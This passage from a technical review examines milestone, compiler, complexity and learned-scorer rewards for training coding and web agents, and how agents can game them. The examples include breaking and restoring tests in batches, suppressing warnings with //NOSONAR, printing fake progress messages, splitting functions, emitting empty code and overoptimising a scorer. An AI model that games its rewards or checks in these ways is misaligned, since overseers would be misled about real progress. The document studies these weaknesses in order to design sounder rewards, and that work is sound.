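The benefit must have come from better credit assignment, because the training program discarded every group in which all attempts failed or all succeeded. Cui and colleagues tested checkpoints every five training steps and reported the best one for each method, which probably makes all the trained scores somewhat too high.

As the weight on either potential increased, making the milestone rewards larger, success first rose and then fell. The fall was steeper for verification. The team suggests that strong process rewards discourage exploration.

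SWE-MILE also helped agents write whole repositories from a specification. For this task, the team used a 35-billion-parameter model, dropped the navigation potential and counted passing tests directly. Compared with GRPO, the average score rose from 51.3 to 54.7 on one benchmark and from 28.0 to 33.1 on the other, again with fewer turns.

### Whether potential differences prevent gaming

According to Cui and colleagues, rewards based on potential differences "naturally prevent reward hacking". This is true for two simple tricks. Rereading a file doesn't raise the navigation potential, and breaking a test and then repairing it returns the verification potential to where it started. If the agent repairs the test on the next step, the step that broke it recovers 18% of the penalty as backward credit, but its credit stays negative.

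The claim fails in other cases because SWE-MILE leaves out the final reset that the shaping theorem requires, so an agent keeps its milestone rewards when it fails. Suppose one policy fully fixes a hard bug in 10% of attempts and makes no progress in the rest. Another always opens the relevant files and repairs 3 of 4 target tests, but never fixes the bug. If the final reward and all potential changes are added up, the second policy earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.2, more than the first policy's average of 0.1 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.125.

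Resetting the final potential wouldn't fully solve this problem. The deduction would fall mainly on the last action, because only a discounted fifth of it reaches earlier steps. To restore the guarantee, the algorithm would also have to count all later rewards in full when crediting an action.

An agent can exploit the whole-repository version more directly. To stop a single edit from dominating the reward, this version counts at most 3 newly passing tests or 6 newly failing ones per action, at 0.1 each. If an edit breaks 20 tests at once, for example by disabling a shared module, the agent loses only 0.6. If it then restores the tests in batches of no more than 3, it earns 2.0, a net gain of 1.4 without improving the code. The program tests consecutive edits to the same files together, which would block some versions of this trick. The trained agents also took fewer turns than agents trained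 with GRPO, so they probably weren't repeating such cycles.

An agent can also collect the full navigation reward by opening every file it can, since opening irrelevant files doesn't reduce the reward. The potential increases with *recall* (the share of relevant files that the agent finds) but doesn't depend on *precision* (the share of opened files that are relevant).

Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, measured what happens when a reward favours recall. Their agent searches a repository and submits a list of the files that a developer would need to edit. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two versions of the reward. The F1 score gives precision and recall equal importance, while F2 gives more to recall. If the agent submits the one correct file and three wrong ones, F1 is 0.4 and F2 is 0.625. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks,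 the results were:

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.67 | 48.46 | 55.09 |
| Then F1 reward | 72.67 | 64.77 | 67.29 |
| Then F2 reward | 75.80 | 47.02 | 55.47 |

Compared with the F1 reward, F2 raised recall by about 3 percentage points and lowered precision by about 18. On tasks in seven other programming languages, F2 also raised recall, from 52.81 to 58.89, and lowered precision, from 67.07 to 49.90.

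These are outcome rewards for a submitted list, so the result applies only indirectly to files that a coding agent reads along the way. An agent that reads one unnecessary file mostly wastes time, which is less serious than giving a developer a long list of wrong files. SWE-MILE's agents also didn't seem to explore the repository aimlessly. They took 81.8 turns on SWE-bench Verified with the navigation reward, compared with 87.3 without it. The reward's weight of 0.05 may be too small to encourage indiscriminate reading.

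A small penalty for extra turns could help if an agent takes more turns than it needs. Lasbordes and colleagues reduced the F1 reward by 1% for each turn after the second, up to 8%. Attempts became much shorter, and F1 hardly changed (67.34 against 67.29).

Both methods are also limited because they identify the relevant files from one human fix. An agent earns less navigation credit if it finds a valid repair in other files or learns what it needs from documentation the human didn't edit.

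Agents could also edit the tests. SWE-MILE's software rejects and reverses changes to protected test files, and the agent loses 0.25, the same penalty as for a formatting error. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for agents that see the result of one target test while they work. An agent earns 0 if it changes forbidden tests, and only a small part of the full reward if it passes the visible test without fixing the whole bug.

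### Compiler errors and silenced warnings

A compiler checks code without needing tests. A language server, the program behind an editor's error markings, can also report undefined names and incompatible types, and show where the code uses a particular function. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward based on these reports:

potential = −0.5D + 0.4S + 0.1A

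D is the number of reported problems. S, from 0 to 1, measures whether an edit has passed safety checks, such as a preview of its effects. A, also from 0 to 1, measures how confidently the software has identified the piece of code the agent means. The weights come from Zhang's worked examples, which use γ = 1. The reward for an action is the change in potential, minus 0.5 if the tool reports a failure such as a conflicting edit.

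In one example, an agent renames a function from `load_data` to `read_data`. The number of problems falls from 5 to 2, the safety score rises from 0 to 1 and the confidence score rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward is:

0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924

In another case, an edit conflicts with the existing code and none of the three measures improves, so the reward is −0.5. Zhang notes that this penalty may change which policy is best, since it isn't a difference in potential. An agent could avoid the penalty by not attempting difficult edits.

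The formula counts reported problems regardless of cause. A single missing import can produce several errors, so fixing it may earn a larger reward than correcting a serious mistake that produces only one. Deleting a faulty function also removes its errors, though new ones may appear in code that still calls it. The program compares two problem counts only when they cover the same part of the code, because an agent could otherwise appear to make progress by checking a smaller area.

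Agents can also silence warnings without fixing anything. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) gives examples from SonarQube, a tool that checks code for faults. Adding the comment `//NOSONAR` to a line of Java suppresses every warning on that line. An annotation can suppress all warnings of one type in a class, including warnings about code added later. If a tool stops counting suppressed warnings, silencing three earns the same 1.5 points as fixing them. Using potential differences doesn't prevent this, because silencing the warnings raises the potential too.

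Some warnings are false alarms, so agents should be allowed to suppress those. *CodeCureAgent* describes an agent that decides whether a warning is genuine, then either fixes the code or suppresses the warning. A reward could keep counting a suppressed warning as a problem until a separate check confirms that it was a false alarm.

Zhang reports no training experiments, so it is unclear how much an agent would learn from this reward. Zhang does prove that the calculation is repeatable under fixed conditions and that an action earns no negative reward if no measure gets worse and the tool reports no failure. Code can compile without warnings and still do the wrong thing, so Zhang presents the signal as an addition to a reward for completing the task.

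### How far a program runs

Partial credit has helped in machine-learning engineering, where an agent's early programs often crash before producing anything that can be scored. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. For each task, the agent writes a program that trains a separate model and makes predictions on data with hidden answers. An outcome reward based on those predictions is the same for a program that fails to load the data and one that does everything correctly but saves its results in the wrong place.

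To tell failed programs apart, a frozen copy of the original language model adds print statements to the agent's program, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading code. Other statements mark when the program has imported its libraries, built a model, trained it or made predictions. The reward software runs the program and searches its output for these messages. A program that produces no valid predictions scores −10, plus 0.1 for each of up to seven messages. If the predictions are valid, the program receives its competition score, generally between −1 and 1.

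The agent receives this reward only after the program has run, so it is partial credit for a failed result. The reward ranks failed programs by how far they got, but it can't show which line caused the crash.

Adding the messages to ordinary PPO training improved the best solutions by an average of 22.06%. Average scores also rose faster in the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues plotted them, and fewer training runs failed to produce any valid program. The trained model scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, on 8 of the 12 tasks, though other changes to the training also contributed. The team chose tasks on which the small model could produce a valid submission before training.

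To prevent gaming, the model that inserts the messages is frozen, so it can't learn to put them in the wrong places. The agent could still write `print("loaded data")` itself, and the search would accept it, but the reward scale limits the benefit. A failed program can score at most −9.3, while a poor but valid one typically scores at least −1. Yang and colleagues used PPO. Under GRPO, this gap might not discourage faking progress, because normalisation magnifies small differences between failed attempts.

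The messages also can't discourage valid solutions that avoid the intended work. In one task, the agent had to select the words in a tweet that expressed its sentiment. Without partial credit, it learned to skip machine learning and apply the competition's scoring formula directly to the text. A valid submission receives only its competition score, so if a program trains no model, its score isn't reduced for missing the message for training one.

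## Coding agents: reduced complexity

When a developer asks an agent to simplify working code, every test already passes, so the tests can detect only whether the agent has broken something, not whether it has made progress. If tests are the only source of reward, attempts that all pass earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. Cyclomatic complexity could provide a measure of progress, since a program can calculate it with little computation after every edit. But an agent can lower it without making the code simpler.

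### Counting decisions

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe described in 1976, is one more than the number of decisions in an ordinary function. Each `if`, loop, `and` or `or` counts as one decision. This Python function calculates a delivery charge:

```
def delivery_charge(order):
    if order.total > 50 and order.country == "US":
        return 0
    for item in order.items:
        if item.heavy:
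            return 20
    return 5
```

It contains four decisions (the first `if`, the `and`, the loop and the second `if`), so its complexity is 5. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

The measure is meant to indicate how hard a function is to test and change. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) states that a function with more paths is harder to follow and to test. Anyone who edits the delivery rules has to check that every path still gives the right charge.

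The count doesn't reflect most of the other things that make code hard to change, such as unclear names, duplicated code and long lists of arguments. Three nested `if` statements count the same as three in a row, although most people find the nested ones harder to read. The count also doesn't measure correctness. If the function above returned 0 for every order, its complexity would fall to 1.

### Splitting a function

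Suppose a function that prices an order contains 11 decisions, giving it a complexity of 12, above the team's limit of 10. The agent moves 6 of the decisions into one helper function and 5 into another. The helpers have complexities of 7 and 6, and the original function, which now only calls them, has a complexity of 1. Every function is now within the limit, but the program still contains all 11 decisions.

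Two other edits bring the function under the limit as well. The agent could replace five `if` statements that choose a tax rate by country with a table of rates, or it could simply delete five decisions that the program needs:

| Measure | Before | Split into helpers | Table of tax rates | Needed code deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest complexity of any function | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average complexity per function | 12 | 4.7 | 7 | 7 |
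| Total complexity | 12 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Decisions in the whole program | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Same behaviour as before | – | Yes | Yes | No |

A reward for lowering the highest complexity of any function gives all three edits the same score. A reward based on average complexity favours the split, while one based on the total penalises it because each new function adds 1. A reward based on the number of decisions in the whole program gives the split nothing, but none of these complexity measures distinguishes the table of tax rates from the deletion.

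Splitting a function can still make the code easier to test and change. Suppose the 11 decisions are plain `if` statements, one after another, with 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of outcomes. If one helper calculates the discount and the other the delivery charge, and neither affects the other, a tester can check them separately, with 2⁶ + 2⁵ = 96 combinations. A developer can also change the delivery rules without reading the discount code. If the second helper depends on variables that the first one changes, the tester still has to consider them together, and the developer has to read both.

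In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) asked an agent to improve 24,620 short competition programs. The agent worked on each program twice, once with a tool that reported structural faults and a health score from 1 to 10, and once without it. In Java, moving code into a new method made up 45% of the agent's changes with the tool and 6% without it. Far fewer methods were too long or too complex afterwards. However, warnings about methods with too many arguments rose 347%, from 1,080 to 4,825, compared with 161% without the tool. The agent had moved some of the difficulty from inside the methods to the connections between them.

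The larger edits also broke more programs. The share that passed their tests was 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points lower with the tool, depending on the language, although the share that both passed and had a better health score was 21 to 26 points higher. The tool made a successful improvement less likely in the least healthy programs, where a complexity reward would offer the most points.

### Feedback on complexity while the agent works

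Chapados and colleagues gave agents complexity reports. After each turn in which the agent changed code, a program measured the complexity of the changed functions and sent the agent a list of any above 6, with an instruction to reduce them to 6 or less. A second kind of report listed new or edited lines that the agent's own tests didn't run.

To separate the effect of the measurements from that of general advice, the team compared five conditions:

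- no messages
- a reminder with advice on writing maintainable code, but no measurements
- the reminder with the complexity report
- the reminder with the report on untested lines
- the reminder with both reports

The reminder suggested simplifying nested code, using lookup tables and moving separate responsibilities into clearly named helpers. It also told agents not to create arbitrary one-line functions and to put correctness first.

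The team tested four models under each condition, two with publicly available weights (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two proprietary (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). The models worked on three sets of Python tasks. In Commit0, agents rebuild 25 libraries from their specifications. In SlopCodeBench, the agent builds a program in three to eight stages, extending its own code as the specification grows and starting each stage without its earlier conversation. The team used 35 of its 36 problems. In SWE-EVO, agents update existing projects to their next release, and the team used 35 updates from six projects.

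The main measure of structure was the *erosion index*, adapted from SlopCodeBench. It is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions above a threshold, here 10:

erosion = sum of c√n over functions with c above 10 ÷ sum of c√n over all functions

Here c is a function's complexity and n is its number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function contributes 12 × √64 = 96 and each small one contributes 4 × √16 = 16, so the erosion is 96 ÷ 128 = 0.75. Splitting the large function into helpers with complexities of 7 and 6 reduces the erosion to 0.

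The complexity report lowered erosion for all four models in Commit0 and SlopCodeBench, compared with the reminder alone:

| Model | Commit0, reminder only | Change with complexity report | SlopCodeBench, reminder only | Change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
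| GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

In SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.133 to 0.383, and adding the report removed nearly all the erosion that remained. For Claude Haiku 5.5, most of the reduction came from the reminder, which lowered erosion by 0.383; the report lowered it by another 0.045. The report on untested lines did not lower erosion by itself, and in SlopCodeBench it raised erosion for three of the models.

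The effect in SWE-EVO was much smaller, with an average fall of about 0.004 from a starting level of 0.33. Most of the code in those projects existed before the agent started work. The fall was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

Chapados and colleagues found no detectable effect on correctness, measured with hidden tests, for any model on any benchmark. The reports could still reduce correctness, because some of the uncertainty intervals include losses of 6 percentage points or more. In SlopCodeBench, agents that received both reports passed 1.7 points fewer tests on average (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). In a joint statistical analysis, their odds of passing a test were 0.82 times those of agents given only the reminder (interval 0.70 to 0.96), which would lower a 75% chance of passing to about 71%. With the complexity report alone, the average difference was +0.3 points,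 so any loss may have more to do with handling two reports than with simplifying code.

### How much of the improvement was splitting

To measure how much of the result came from splitting functions, the team recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were part of its caller. In Commit0, between 3% and 46% of the original difference remained, depending on the model and the reports it received. In SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for three models. The fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, had little erosion to begin with.

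The SlopCodeBench results look better when measured by the number of decisions in the whole program. That number fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models, so their agents did write simpler programs. The two results are compatible because a merged function cut from 40 decisions to 32 is still well above the threshold. On Commit0, the number of decisions fell by 16% for GPT-6 Luna but hardly changed for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 Flash, whose lower erosion came mostly from splitting functions.

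The team examined 20 of the largest complexity reductions and judged that 17 had split the code into named, testable parts. The recalculation undoes these useful splits along with the pointless ones, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement was superficial.

### From feedback to rewards

Chapados and colleagues gave agents the complexity report as text in their context. They did not train the models or reward them for lowering the complexity score, but their experiment shows that current models can act on such a measurement. In SlopCodeBench, 94% to 97% of the functions listed in the report ended within the limit, compared with 4% to 18% of the overly complex functions that agents edited when they received only the reminder. The measurement is also practical, since the added messages typically made up about 1% or less of the tokens that the agents processed.

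It doesn't show what an agent would learn from a complexity reward. A model that reads a report can also follow the advice against pointless helpers, because nothing in its training depends on the score. With a reward, training reinforces whatever lowers the number, and splitting a function is usually easier than finding a simpler method. The erosion index would be a particularly awkward reward because of its threshold. In the three-function example, if the large function started with a complexity of 40, reducing it to 11 would lower erosion only from 0.91 to 0.73, but reducing it to 10 would lower erosion to 0.

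Feedback may also make the reward unnecessary. Training would mainly benefit a designer who wants the agent to write simpler code without receiving reports.

Rewarding each edit is also a problem because refactoring can make code worse before it makes it better. In one session that Hagatulah and colleagues examined, the agent's first structural edit lowered the health score from 8.95 to 7.83, and the next raised it to 9.24. If each edit's reward were the change in score, the rewards would be −1.12 and +1.41. The total is positive, but an algorithm that credits each edit only with its own reward would discourage the first edit, even if the second depended on it.

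### Training on quality alone

Most training experiments on code quality avoid this timing problem by scoring only the finished program. The quality score is therefore part of an outcome reward, but the experiments still show how a model responds when a quality measure affects its training.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present a method called REAL. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only for code in which an automatic checker found no faults. The model learned to produce empty code or comments, which passed the check. A reward for low complexity has the same weakness, because an empty function has the lowest possible complexity.

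REAL therefore combines the quality check with the share of tests passed, and gives −1 to programs that don't run. The team compared this combination with each reward alone on programming problems where the quality check looked mainly for missing or inconsistent data types. These are the percentages of problems on which models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters passed the tests, the quality check or both:

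| Reward | 0.5B: tests | 0.5B: quality | 0.5B: both | 7B: tests | 7B: quality | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Quality only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Both (REAL) | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

With the quality reward alone, the smaller model wrote code that rarely had detected faults but was nearly always wrong. The larger model's test score fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Adding the tests to the reward prevented the loss in both models and reduced quality only slightly. However, the reward and the evaluation used the same quality check, which a program can pass even if it has a single function with 40 decisions.

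*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code and found that methods which optimise a single automatic measure tend to encourage gaming. In one study, effectively empty output received a perfect score on a maintainability index. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

Kadam also ran a training experiment that avoided this limitation. It used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing the tests without any faults reported by code-checking tools. With the best of four attempts chosen in each case, training reduced maintainability faults per thousand lines from 19.2 to 12.9 for one model and from 20.7 to 14.0 for the other. Cognitive complexity, a related measure that also accounts for nesting, fell much less, from 8.9 to 8.4 and from 9.9 to 9.4 per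 function. Kadam concludes that the improvement did not carry over to measures outside the reward. An agent trained to reduce cyclomatic complexity could likewise lower the count without making its code easier to read.

### Rewards that include complexity or splitting

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, included complexity in the reward itself, as one of many possible faults. Their reward for a finished program was:

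reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × quality

Quality is 1 ÷ (1 + W), where W is the sum of the weights of the faults found. Weights range from 0.5 for the mildest faults to 10 for critical ones. Excessive cyclomatic complexity counts as a fault, as do unused code, security weaknesses and missing documentation.

These weights allow clean code to outscore working code. A correctly formatted program that fails every test but has no faults scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7. One that passes every test but has one medium fault, worth 2.5, scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 ÷ 3.5 = 0.64.

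The results were nevertheless mostly good. All three small models tested had higher quality scores when trained with the quality term than without it. The share of tests passed rose from 57% to 69% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and stayed about the same for a Llama model of similar size. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model it fell from 31% to 22%, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss of correctness. In 159 blind comparisons, people preferred the code from the Qwen model trained with the quality term 78.6% of the time. The paper gives no separate result for complexity, so the preference could reflect better documentation or the removal of unused code.

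Code checks can also substitute for running tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Rewarding code that passed static checks, which examine a program without running it, improved test results in three of the four models and sometimes cut training time by up to half. Combining rewards was less reliable. When one model was rewarded for both format and test results, its success rate on a standard set of problems fell from 65.2% to 47.6%. Introducing the rewards in stages avoided most of the loss. The study evaluated models only by tests, so it doesn't show whether the static checks led to cleaner code.

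Palit and Sharma (2024), in *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning*, trained models to move part of a Java method into a new one, as the agent did in the order-pricing example. The reward depended on whether the code was valid, whether it compiled and whether a tool detected the extraction, but not on complexity or test results. A model first trained on developers' own extractions passed 41 of 122 unit tests before reinforcement learning and 66 afterwards. The reward therefore improved correctness indirectly, but the code still failed 56 tests. The reward also counted any detected extraction, whether or not the new method made the code easier to understand. Training on developers' extractions first, and penalizing the model for moving too far from what it had learned, may have kept it from making pointless splits.

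### What to measure alongside complexity

A designer who rewards lower complexity has to check that the program still behaves as before, or the agent will earn a reward for deleting needed code. Existing tests may not cover the deleted part. In refactoring, the original program is available for comparison, so the designer can also run both versions on many inputs, including unusual ones such as an empty list, and look for differences.

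Counting decisions across the whole program removes the reward for splitting a function, even when the split is useful. An agent can still lower the count by hiding a decision. For example, if it multiplies a surcharge by a true-or-false value instead of writing an `if` statement, the program makes the same choice but the count falls by one.

The most direct test of simplified code is whether it is easier to change later. A designer could give an agent the same follow-up task on the original and simplified versions and compare its success rates. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) used a similar method to compare agents' code with people's. Agents failed follow-up tasks more often when they built on code by other agents than on code by people, with success rates differing by up to 13.1%.

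Complexity may not be the reason for that difference. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) had agents do later tasks twice, once starting from their own earlier work and once from the developers' version. Across 100 sequences of changes from 50 Python repositories, the agents' own work made later tasks harder, but the extra difficulty came from tests they had left failing, not from the way they wrote the code. If that holds more widely, keeping earlier tests passing would help later work more than lowering complexity.

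None of these training experiments combined a complexity reward with all three checks. Robeyns and Aitchison came closest by rewarding tests and complexity together, but they did not count decisions across the program or try later changes. Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests, which researchers could use to measure whether code written with complexity feedback is easier to change.

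## Milestones and step scores supplied by models

Tests, cart contents and complexity counts work as milestones because someone has decided what counts as progress and written a program to check it. For most tasks on most websites, nobody has done that. In those cases, a designer can have a language model write subgoals for each task, train a model to score individual actions, or estimate the value of each step from the final results of many attempts. All three methods save human labour but require more computation. Written subgoals and trained scorers can also introduce errors in judging progress.

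### How MiRA turns subgoals into rewards

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents MiRA, a Google DeepMind method for training web agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, uses the instruction and a screenshot of the starting page to divide each task into four subgoals. If the task is to find the cheapest Nintendo Switch card holder that takes at least 15 cards, the subgoals are to search for card holders, filter them by capacity, sort them by price and select the first one. The same model later marks which subgoals the agent had completed by each step of its recorded attempts.

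The number of completed subgoals stays flat for several steps and then jumps. To get a smoother signal, MiRA gives every step a progress label that rises in a straight line from one completion to the next:

progress = (subgoals completed + fraction of the steps to the next completion) ÷ total subgoals

If the agent completes the first of four subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 6, then at step 4 it is halfway between them, and its progress is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. The last stretch runs to the end of the attempt, so final checks count as progress too.

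Another language model learns to predict these labels from the agent's history, and its prediction serves as a potential. Each action then earns:

reward = outcome reward + 0.3 × (predicted progress after the action − predicted progress before it)

The labels come only from successful attempts, so they define progress by routes that worked, and the model has to extrapolate how much progress a dead end represents. The labels also rise between two subgoals regardless of what the agent does there. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by dropping attempts that took 15 or more steps or repeated one action more than five times.

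The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee of an unchanged goal does not apply, partly because the formula omits the discount factor. The formula also makes no final deduction, so an agent that gets halfway and then fails keeps about 0.15, before discounting.

### What the milestones added

WebArena-Lite contains 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, including a shop, a shop's administration pages and a code-hosting service. The full WebArena has 812. The percentages of tasks solved were:

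| Training | Gemma 3 12B, WebArena-Lite | Gemma 3 12B, full WebArena | Llama 3.1 8B, WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | – | – |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9 | 18.8 | 20.6 |
| Then WebRL | 35.1 | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| Then MiRA instead | 43.0 | 30.4 | 41.2 |

The rise from 6.4% to 43.0% overstates the effect of the milestones, because imitation alone accounts for two-thirds of it. WebRL is the better comparison because, like MiRA, it chooses new training tasks that resemble the agent's failures, but it rewards only the final result. With the same Gemma model and amount of training, MiRA solved 13 more tasks than WebRL, a difference of 7.9 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues removed the learned potential from MiRA, its success rate fell to about 35%, close to WebRL's.

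The paper's summary compares MiRA's 43.0% with WebRL's 38.8%, which is the score of WebRL's published Llama model. When MiRA also used Llama, its lead was only 2.4 points. WebRL's developers had reported 42.4% for their model under their own test conditions.

With Gemma, success rates improved most over WebRL on the shop administration pages (from 40.0% to 54.3%) and the code-hosting site (from 43.3% to 56.7%), where tasks follow strict procedures. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 28.9% on the shopping site and did not change on map tasks.

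MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The rate of getting stuck midway fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, while the rate of stopping on the wrong page or with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw this second tendency in all their trained agents. They attribute it partly to the model that judges the final result, which often checks that the agent has reached the right page but not that its answer is right. Better milestones would not correct this fault in the outcome reward.

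One complete training run took about three days on eight GPUs, and the method needs a capable model to write and check the subgoals. The trained agent runs without these extra models. An agent that can't complete even the first subgoal learns nothing from the subgoals.

### Whether subgoals predict success

Before relying on generated subgoals, a designer can test whether attempts that complete more of them succeed more often. Wang and colleagues reported three main figures:

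- The *precision* was 0.79, so 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal also completed the task.
- The *recall* was 0.60, so 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal. The other 40% took a different route or did something the checker missed.
- The *AUROC* was 0.84. If someone picks one successful and one failed attempt at random, this is the chance that the successful one completed more subgoals, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

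For example, the precision and recall would fit a sample in which 48 attempts completed every subgoal, 63 completed the task and 38 did both.

Finer subgoals made completing them all stronger evidence of success, but harder to do. Using six subgoals instead of three raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85 and lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56. With the same kind of subgoals and the same checker, the AUROC also differed by agent. It was 0.79 for attempts by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

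Mondal and Wang (2026), in *JHiMA-WebRL*, ran a similar test on an agent made of two models: a decomposer that lists subtasks and a second model that carries them out. For each training task, the decomposer wrote three lists and the second model made seven attempts at each. Training compared each attempt with others that followed the same list, and compared the lists by their average success. Only final results earned a reward. The agent solved 37.2% of tasks in a revised version of WebArena-Lite, up from 35.1% before reinforcement learning, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

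Another language model then judged which subtasks each attempt had completed. Subtask completion predicted success about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, with AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.838. But the agent was never rewarded for completing subtasks, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it were.

### Prediction under pressure

A measure that predicts success well can stop doing so once an agent trains on it. In ordinary attempts, reaching subgoals and succeeding are correlated largely because both depend on the same skill. An agent that can use a shop's filters can probably also find the right card holder. But a reward for subgoals reinforces any behavior that satisfies the checker, whether or not it requires that skill. The agent might sort by price and click the first item even if the filter failed and the item holds only ten cards.

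Of the 48 sampled attempts that completed every subgoal, 38 succeeded. Suppose training teaches the agent a shortcut that completes every subgoal in another 52 attempts without completing the task. Then 100 attempts complete every subgoal but only 38 succeed, so precision falls from 79% to 38%. No test on the original attempts could have revealed this, because none of them used the shortcut.

MiRA's AUROC of 0.84 is somewhat more reassuring than the JHiMA-WebRL figures because it shows that the subgoals still predicted success after the agent had trained on them. But Wang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the same model before that training, so the link between subgoals and success may have weakened during it.

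They also varied the weight on the progress reward:

| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 30.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

These runs were separate from the main experiment, so the best result is below 43.0%. A weight of 0.3 raised the success rate, while 0.5 and 0.8 lowered it below the rate with no progress reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that large weights made the agent pursue subgoals at the expense of the task. That is plausible, but the sweep recorded only success. The evidence would have been more direct if it had shown completed subgoals rising as success fell.

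The team says the sweep used a held-out validation set drawn from WebArena-Lite, but every percentage in the sweep matches a whole number of tasks out of 165, the size of the entire test set. If the team chose the weight on the same tasks it used for the final comparison, MiRA's reported lead is probably slightly inflated.

### Checklists for single actions

A subgoal reward can come after the agent has acted, but a step scorer can also judge an action beforehand, which matters when the action can't be undone. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can't book a plane ticket eight times and keep the best attempt.

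Their scorer, a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters, first writes a checklist for the task. For each proposed action, it then writes a short comment and estimates the probability that each item is done, in progress or not done. An item's score is the probability of "done" plus half the probability of "in progress", and the action's score is the average of its item scores. If one of four items is certainly done, one is certainly in progress and two are certainly not done, the action's score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.375.

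The checklists are deliberately coarse so that different routes can score equally well. An item might be "filter the results", without naming the filters or their order. People still wrote the instructions and demonstrated the tasks for the training data, and the scorer learned from about 40,000 comparisons between a demonstrated action and a worse one.

Kim and colleagues had an agent propose five actions at each step and used the scorer to choose among them. On WebArena-Lite, this raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, from 23.6% to 34.5%, and the success rate of the larger GPT-4o from 31.5% to 39.4%. GPT-4o mini reached only 24.2% when it scored its own actions with a checklist, so the gain depended on training the scorer.

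The scorer still made mistakes that could mislead an agent in training. It gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen held the answer, and some checklists required a filter that the website did not have. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. It would test the scorer much more severely than picking the best of five actions does, because thousands of updates would all push the agent towards higher scores.

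### Scores learned from past attempts

Two methods, both called AgentPRM, don't use demonstrations of good and bad steps. In Choudhury's version, a scorer trained on past attempts estimates the return after each action, and the agent trains to raise that estimate while staying close to its previous policy. The updated agent then makes new attempts, a new scorer trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

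A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1% over three rounds. Choosing the best-scored of 16 possible actions at each step raised the final rate to 91.0%. Each round required at least 10,000 attempts.

Choudhury also found that training the agent too long against one scorer made it worse. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall, eventually dropping from 82% to 70%, while the scorer's reward kept rising. The scorer had learned from attempts by the agent's earlier policy, and the agent had begun to behave in ways those attempts did not cover. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. Retraining the scorer on the new policy's attempts reduced the problem, but a designer can't tell when to retrain without also measuring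 real success.

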